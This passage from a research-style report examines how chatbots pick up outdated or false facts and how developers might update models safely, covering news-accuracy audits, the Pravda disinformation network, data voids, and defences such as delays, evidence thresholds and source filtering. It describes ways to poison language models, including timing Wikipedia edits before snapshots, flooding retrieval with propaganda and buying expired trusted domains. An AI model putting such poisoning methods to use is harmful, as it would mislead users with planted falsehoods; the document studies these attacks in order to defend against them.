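Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit that gives a fairer picture, because it tested six commercial chatbots on both true and false premises. The questions covered current news from six regional BBC services. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the best chatbots were right 88 to 96 percent of the time. When the questions contained subtle false premises, their accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent. Chatbots rejected a true premise in the WIRED test but accepted false ones in this audit. This could be because a subtle false detail fits what a model already expects, while the capture of a president does not. If so, chatbots judge premises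 partly by plausibility, much as models did in Slocum's training experiments.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a Moscow-based disinformation operation, publishes falsehoods more to influence chatbots' answers than to persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a group that tracks disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. In an early 2025 audit, NewsGuard found that the ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time.

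The claims could have reached the answers through training or retrieval, and researchers disagree about which matters more. In training, AI companies' crawlers collect the articles, and a later model learns the claims from them. Retrieval happens when a search returns one of the articles and the model relies on it. According to Axios, NewsGuard mentions both search results and web crawlers. The remedy depends on the route, since filtering propaganda from training data would not stop a chatbot from finding a new article through search.

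The network published enough articles that training on them could implant false claims in a model. If its 3.6 million articles were spread evenly over an illustrative 1,000 claims, each claim would have 3,600 articles, which is within the range that typically implanted a false fact in Slocum's experiments. But in a real update, developers would remove many of the articles as duplicates, and reliable reporting would contradict the better-known claims. Training is therefore most likely to implant claims that hardly anyone else writes about.

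The evidence for retrieval is better, at least in some cases. In a 2026 audit, NewsGuard asked Claude about pro-Kremlin falsehoods as a typical user would. Claude repeated the false claims 15 percent of the time and cited Russian state-affiliated media every time. A citation suggests the model read the page while answering, though a system could answer from stored knowledge and then look for a page that agrees.

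Lin and Blachez attribute the higher failure rate in Mandarin to differences between the English and Mandarin sources and systems that chatbots rely on. Either search or training could explain it. A Mandarin question may lead a search engine to state media, or it may bring out claims that the model learned from Mandarin training text.

Testers could better distinguish falsehoods learned in training from those found through search by asking about a claim that first appeared after the model's cutoff, since the model can't have learned it in training. They could also ask the same questions with search on and off. Developer interfaces sometimes allow this, but companies can object, as they did to Full Fact, that the test didn't use the product most people have. In the consumer product, outsiders usually see only the answer and perhaps some citations. If a wrong answer has no citations, the system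 may not have searched, may have found nothing useful, or may have failed to use what it found.

### Few good pages to find

When reliable sources have written little about a subject, a network can affect retrieval without publishing millions of articles. Researchers call these gaps in coverage data voids. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) cites the organisation's earlier research showing that hostile groups can influence chatbots by publishing on such subjects. The main advantage of a large network is that it can fill many gaps at once. Breaking news creates a temporary gap, because for the first hour or two there may be as many pages repeating a hoax as reporting the truth.

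Chatbots may also lack access to news that people can read. In 2024 NewsGuard found that 67 percent of top news sites asked AI companies' crawlers to stay away, and warned that this might lead chatbots to rely on worse sources. A chatbot can then find few good sources on an event that was well reported.

Finding the right page also seems to be the main difficulty with ordinary news. In the audit that Stanford HAI describes, retrieval failures caused more than 70 percent of the errors, and chatbots that found a correct source almost always took the correct answer from it. Chatbots did worst on news in Hindi, answering 79 percent of questions correctly compared with 89 to 91 percent elsewhere. Even for news in other languages, they relied heavily on English-language sources, which can report different figures from local ones. English Wikipedia was the most-cited source overall. A chatbot asked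 in Arabic about Mansouri's appointment might rely on an outdated English page.

If the search is the weak point, giving models better sources should help more than asking them to be more skeptical. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* supports this. Researchers asked 15 models to predict the ratings that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had given to more than 6,000 political claims over 18 years. The models struggled, but they improved when the researchers supplied selected evidence. This task is easier than judging breaking news in one respect, because PolitiFact had already investigated every claim. In the first hours of an event, such evidence may not exist.

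### Outdated voting rules

Most stale answers concern less dramatic facts than the capture of a president, such as voting rules. In the US, these rules differ between states and often between counties, and they can change from one election to the next. An official page may list a registration deadline that was correct for the last election but is no use to a voter today.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported the results that month in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. In October, 14 percent of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot received the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent.

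As with Full Fact's test, part of the dispute is about what the testers measured. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the website, which weakens that objection. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. The 14 percent figure combines answers that used to be right with answers that never were, so it doesn't measure how much of the problem comes from outdated information.

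Other studies have found higher error rates with broader questions. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A long answer about an election makes many more claims that could be wrong than an answer about a polling date, so this figure doesn't contradict the 14 percent.

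For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure, and some chatbots gave materially different answers to the same question on different days. Testers should therefore ask each question more than once, because a single answer can be unusually good or bad.

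The product can also change during a study. The States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, collected nearly 1,000 answers to voters' questions in late 2025 and early 2026. According to its *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search began replacing many of its written summaries with lists of links around 2 February. Results from before and after the change therefore measure two different services with the same name. When the researchers asked Google's AI why the change was made, it mentioned both accuracy and making money from search, but a chatbot's explanation is poor evidence of why a company changed its product.

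A chatbot can reduce the harm from an outdated answer about voting by sending voters to a source that officials keep current. The States United Democracy Center found that the AI services it tested directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

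## Choices in building an update process

Anyone who builds an update process has to decide where to put new facts, how long to wait before accepting them, how much evidence to require, which sources to leave out, and how to find and reverse mistakes. Researchers have used hundreds of thousands of real changes to compare ways of storing new facts. There is much less evidence on the other decisions, and several steps that sound sensible are still only proposals.

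### Weights or an external store

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared direct editing, fine-tuning and retrieval on their benchmark WikiBigEdit, which has 506,035 questions based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They gave the changes in eight batches to five open models, each with about 7 or 8 billion weights.

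When the researchers edited models directly with ROME or MEMIT, accuracy collapsed within a few hundred edits, while Wikidata supplied over 100,000 usable changes in a single month. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights worked for roughly the first 100,000 changes and then got steadily worse. When the researchers blended the new weights with the earlier ones after each batch, the models learned less at first but kept learning new changes through all eight batches.

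Retrieval did best, with almost perfect accuracy on the original questions and 79 percent on rephrased ones, and it at most doubled the time needed to answer. Accuracy hardly improved on questions that combined two facts, partly because the system found both facts for only 10 percent of them.

The comparison overstates how well retrieval works, because the store contained the benchmark's own questions and answers. A system that has to find the answer in news articles would do worse. Like other snapshot tests, the benchmark also counts every edit as correct, even one about who supervised the studies of the medieval poet Omar Khayyám.

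Training on changed facts can also damage stable ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports tests of several methods on Qwen3 8B, using facts that changed between monthly Wikipedia snapshots. Most methods improved on either the changed or the stable facts but got worse on the other. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, was the only method that avoided this tradeoff among those that alter the weights. But GRPO needs a way to grade answers, so someone must first decide which new values are right.

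Changes to an external store take effect much faster than fine-tuning. *KARLA* (2026) altered facts in a knowledge base and asked 1,072 questions about them. Its system gave the altered answer 96.1 percent of the time immediately after the swap, whereas fine-tuning took hundreds of training steps. The altered facts were invented, so a false entry would take effect just as quickly.

Most retrieval systems add new documents and leave the old ones in place, so a search may return articles naming both Akhannouch and Mansouri. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called ERASE that revises its stored facts whenever a document arrives. It finds the stored facts most similar to the document, and a language model classifies each one as supported, contradicted or unaffected by the document. ERASE then marks the contradicted facts false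 from that date or rewrites them, and adds the new facts. After an article about the death of Elizabeth II, for example, it can change the entry on Scotland's head of state.

In tests on news articles and simulated conversations, ERASE improved accuracy over ordinary retrieval by 7 to 13 percentage points with one model and 6 to 10 with another. It didn't help when a change followed only indirectly from the text, such as when one person's new job meant that two others were no longer colleagues. Adding a section of conversation used about 42,000 tokens, as many as answering 25 questions, which is reasonable if people ask far more questions than there are documents to add.

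ERASE treats the newest document as correct. Given a hoax that Lyon is now the capital of France, it would mark the entry for Paris false and might rewrite other entries about the French capital. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's false facts would spread in this way, and suggest vetting each article. Their news tests can't measure how much damage this would do, because crowd workers had confirmed that every article matched a real fact.

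*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026) recommends retrieval for facts that change often, need a traceable source or may have to be removed later. It recommends training only for stable facts that people use constantly, or for systems without retrieval. This seems right for officeholders and records, but a developer can't ignore the weights. In the *KARLA* experiments, when a model read the altered facts in its prompt, accuracy was 89.1 percent for the least popular quarter of subjects but only 77.8 percent for the most popular. A chatbot may also answer without retrieving anything, as probably happened when ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro.

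### How long to wait

Waiting gives other people time to find and remove false text. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this matters for Wikipedia because developers train on periodic snapshots rather than the live site. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot even if somebody reverts it minutes later.

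The researchers estimated from public edit histories that an attacker could have gotten false edits to 6.5 percent of English articles into the snapshot. They made no edits, and they expect that bans and limits on rapid editing would prevent an attack on that scale. More than half of the other language editions they examined were easier to attack than the English one.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes two defences. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody could predict when a particular article would be copied. Malicious edits take an average of 2.5 hours to revert, so by the paper's calculation, spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90 percent of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a while and apply corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Accepting corrections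 only from trusted moderators would stop an attacker from using the waiting period to delete true edits.

A developer can apply the second idea to other sources by saving a page and checking it again later. How long to wait depends on the costs. Suppose a share $p$ of edits is false, and editors remove false edits at a constant rate, after a mean time $T$. The chance that a false edit is still there after a delay $D$ is $e^{-D/T}$. If each accepted falsehood costs $F$ and each day of delay costs $S$ per edit, the expected cost per edit is

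$$C(D) = pF\,e^{-D/T} + SD$$

A longer delay is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than it causes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

$$D^* = T \ln\frac{pF}{ST}$$

With illustrative values of $T$ = 1 day, $p$ = 0.02, $F$ = 1,000 and $S$ = 1, the best delay is about 3 days, which cuts the total expected harm per edit from 20 to 4. If a falsehood did ten times as much harm, the best delay would rise only to 5.3 days. If each day of delay did ten times as much harm, it would fall to 0.7 days, or about 17 hours. When $pF$ is less than $ST$, the developer should not wait.

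Real corrections don't arrive at a constant rate. Carlini and colleagues found that editors made about 50 percent of reversions within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. With their average reversion time of 2.5 hours and the other values unchanged, the formula gives a best delay of about 13 hours. Only 0.5 percent of false edits should remain by then, but their measurements show that over 10 percent would. The true share is probably higher, because the measurements leave out false edits that nobody ever reverted. Waiting about a day gives editors time to remove the obvious hoaxes, but a false claim about a minor official may survive much longer.

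A developer could use Wikipedia's own data to vary the delay. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* describes a data feed that flags articles about major breaking news and scores the risk that editors will revert a revision. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals*, such signals give context and are not judgements of accuracy. A high revert risk might justify a longer wait. The breaking-news flag is harder to use because false edits are probably more common during a major event, but delay also does more harm.

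One way to reduce the conflict is to use different delays for the store and the weights. The store could show a new claim immediately and label it as unconfirmed, while training waits several days. None of these studies tested this combination, but a mistake is much easier to remove from the store than from the weights.

### How much evidence to require

After the wait, the developer still has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Let $q$ be the probability that a reported change is genuine, as estimated with the Bayesian calculation. Accepting the report has an expected cost of $(1-q)F$, since it does harm only if the report is false. If missing a genuine change costs $M$, rejecting the report has an expected cost of $qM$. The developer should therefore accept when

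$$(1-q)F < qM, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If accepting a falsehood and missing a real change are equally harmful, the threshold for accepting a reported change is a probability of 0.5 that it is real. If accepting a falsehood is four times as harmful, the threshold is 0.8. With the illustrative numbers used for offices and capitals, one ordinary report of a new officeholder gives a probability of 0.90, which passes. One report of a new capital gives only 0.08, which fails, but two independent reports give 0.89, which passes. If accepting a falsehood is 20 times as harmful, the threshold is about 0.95, so a new officeholder needs two independent reports and a new capital needs three. Requiring the same number of websites for every fact is therefore too strict for some facts and too lax for others.

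The developer could also ask a person to check the claim. If a check costs $R$ and always gives the right answer, it is the cheapest option when $R$ is less than both $(1-q)F$ and $qM$. With $F$ = 1,000, $M$ = 250 and $R$ = 50, a person should check claims with $q$ between 0.20 and 0.95, and the system can decide the rest automatically.

*Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) describes a system that prepares document changes for review. It breaks new sources into separate claims, compares them with an existing document, and lists which claims are new and which conflict with it. A reviewer can then judge the claims as well as the altered wording. When the researchers updated reports from sources that contradicted each other, the system's reports scored 0.81 for factual support in the sources, compared with 0.67 for a model that rewrote the reports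 directly from the source text.

The experiments had no human reviewers, so the system left out every conflicting claim. Martin and Van Durme explain that deciding which source to believe is an open problem. Leaving out all conflicts would protect the entry for Paris, but it would also keep Mansouri's appointment out until somebody approved it. Martin and Van Durme have not yet tested whether the list of claims helps people review changes faster or more accurately.

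Metales and Grabenheinrich tested automatic acceptance rules on genuine changes and false updates together. Their models, which had 1.5 to 3 billion weights, learned from a stream of short claims. The false updates came from CounterFact. For the genuine changes, they declared 100 other CounterFact statements newly true for the experiment. Trusted sources confirmed about half the true claims and none of the false ones.

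The table shows results for the smallest model. The simulated judge gave the right verdict 90 percent of the time, and phi4 is a real language model with 14 billion weights. The last column gives the two-sided score $d'$, calculated from the other two columns.

| Rule for accepting a claim | Genuine changes learned | False updates believed | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever surprises the model | 99% | Nearly 100% | About 0 |
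| Simulated judge approves | 90% | 18% | 2.2 |
| phi4 approves | 19% | 9% | 0.5 |
| phi4 approves, and the claim doesn't strongly contradict the model | 7% | 6% | 0.1 |
| As above, but accept any contradicting claim that a trusted source confirms | 47% | 7% | 1.4 |

Holding back claims that contradicted the model's stored knowledge blocked 77 percent of false updates but also 75 percent of genuine changes. Similarly, phi4 accepted only 30 percent of genuine changes that a trusted source confirmed, even though it was told in its instructions that the source was correct. It accepted 99 percent of sourced claims when they were true facts about invented people, about whom it had no earlier beliefs.

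The experiment probably exaggerates how hard it is to separate the two kinds of claim. Both came from the same collection of invented statements, so a judge could tell them apart only by their sources. Real changes are often more plausible than random false statements and fit with other news. A judge could use both clues, though a careful hoaxer could imitate them.

Confirmation by a trusted source helped only while the sources were accurate. In a test with the simulated judge, the researchers planted false sources for 30 percent of the false updates. The model then learned 29 percent of the false updates instead of 8 percent, and they made up a larger share of what it learned than with the judge alone. In another test, 30 percent of the sourced changes had an outdated source that still gave the old value, and the model learned 48 percent of genuine changes instead of 63 percent.

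### Which sources to exclude

Some developers remove unreliable sources before training. Tilde, a Latvian company, did this for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights for 34 European languages. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that they first blocked websites linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which are banned in the EU. They found pro-Russian propaganda in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian-language documents into 200 groups by topic. They then removed groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

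The topic filter removes good Russian-language reporting about the war along with the propaganda because it doesn't check documents for accuracy. The model may therefore miss genuine changes described in that reporting. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the model on grammar, reading comprehension and exam questions, which don't show whether the filter made the model's answers about Russia or Ukraine more accurate.

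Excluding state media removes little English text but a much larger share of the text in some other languages. In October 2026, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues) counted state-media articles in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of web text for training language models. State media supplied 0.2 to 0.6 percent of English pages but 17.8 percent of Uyghur, 8.3 percent of Turkmen and 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages.

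These figures include public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. Outlets under state control produced 58.5 percent of the Uyghur state-media pages, or about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. In Norwegian Nynorsk, state media supplied 7.7 percent of pages, all of them from independent broadcasters. A developer who excluded every state-funded outlet would therefore lose some of the best reporting in small languages.

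Separating controlled outlets from independent ones is better, but the labels can change. In 2025 the database behind these figures reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. Li, Haider and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to all years, which is reasonable for a count. A developer who did the same would discard the agency's older articles because of its later label.

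A developer can also lose independent sources without choosing to. Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The latest jump happened mainly because independent publishers blocked web crawlers, so a collection built from whatever a crawler can reach is not neutral.

The evidence is less clear on how much state media harms a model's answers. When four models from 2024 answered questions about disputed territories, retrieving state-media articles lowered their factuality score in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised the score in 7 of 8, but this comparison favours Wikipedia because the score measures agreement with Wikipedia. The results still show that the choice of sources can change an answer, which matters most when a government controls much of the text in a language.

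Any list of approved sources also favours outlets that are already well known. English Wikipedia's list of source ratings covers only a few hundred websites, according to WikiCred's *WikiSignals.org*. The first true report of a change might come from a small local newspaper or a witness while a government denies the change. A developer who accepts only approved sources would then include the denial but miss the true report.

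This is a good argument against using a list to block all other sources, but a developer can still use the list to decide how much each report counts. Suppose a report from an approved source multiplies the odds of a change by 90, as in the earlier example, and one from an unknown source multiplies them by 10. Two independent reports from unknown sources then count for slightly more than one from an approved source. A single report from an unknown source would raise the probability of a new officeholder from 0.095 to 0.51, which is enough to send the claim to a human under the costs above. The developer could also raise a source's weight whenever others later confirm its reports, so a small newspaper with a good record would come to count for more.

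Giving unknown sources some weight makes it easier for a hoaxer to succeed by creating many websites, so the developer has to check that sources are independent. Giving them weight also doesn't help when nobody else can confirm a report, as may happen where one government controls nearly all the news in a language. In that case, it would be better to look for sources in other languages or record that the fact is disputed. The developer has to weigh sources before training, because the apparent credibility of named institutions made little difference to what Slocum's models treated as true.

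Approved sources need regular checks too. Carlini and colleagues found that large collections of web addresses include expired ones that anybody can buy. A new owner could then publish falsehoods under an address that a developer still trusts.

### Checking and undoing an update

Even with these precautions, an update process will sometimes accept a falsehood. Keeping old values with their dates makes the mistake easier to reverse and lets the system answer questions about the past. ERASE gives some evidence for the second benefit. After reading all the news articles, its system could still give 64.8 percent of the answers that had been right at the beginning, compared with 58.2 percent for ordinary retrieval.

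ERASE's records are not complete enough to undo every change. When it rewrites a fact, the new version replaces the old entry. Its dates also show when an article arrived, which may be long after the change took effect. A fuller record would give both dates, the sources for each value, and whether the new value reflects a real change or a correction. If a source proved false, the developer could find every fact that depended on it and restore the old value wherever no other good source supported the new one. This record is a proposal, and ERASE's results don't show how well it would work.

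Falsehoods in the weights are harder to find. Developers can test a model on older knowledge after each update and cancel the update if its accuracy falls. This test did not filter out lies for Metales and Grabenheinrich, who had expected it to be their main protection. With a simulated judge that was right 70 percent of the time, lies made up 14.7 percent of the claims the model learned with the test and 15.3 percent without it. The test also reduced the share of true new facts the model learned, from 67 percent to 40 percent.

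The test failed because learning a false claim barely affected the model's answers about unrelated facts. Cancelling an update also throws away the true claims in the same batch. If 2 percent of claims are false and each batch contains 16 claims, about 28 percent of batches contain at least one false claim. Even a perfect test would discard all of these batches, although most of their claims are true.

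A better test before release would include matched true and false changes. The developer would train a separate copy of the model on the planned update plus some invented reports, calculate its two-sided score, and then delete the copy so that the invented reports never reach users. The developer should ask the copy to verify answers as well as produce them, since the models that Davidson and colleagues updated still confirmed old answers they no longer gave. If the underlying rate of accepting invented reports were 5 percent, a test with 100 of them would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The extra training makes this test expensive, and it remains a proposal. Metales and Grabenheinrich come closest to it, but they compared rules for accepting claims and did not check a finished update before release.

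A developer could also monitor the model's internal preferences during training, using the same log-likelihood gap as *Layer of Truth*. Tracking this gap for several thousand important facts might show that "Lyon" was gaining on "Paris" before the model's answer changed. *Layer of Truth* did not test the gap as an early warning. Real changes, such as Mansouri's appointment, would also trigger the warning, so someone would have to read the new text and decide whether each change was real.

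If the alarm was correct and the model has learned a falsehood, the developer can add replay of accurate text about the fact, but the falsehood may still appear in some answers. Returning to a copy of the model saved before the update and training again without the false text is safer, but it could mean repeating weeks of training to remove one claim. This is a good reason to keep a fact in an external store until it is well confirmed.
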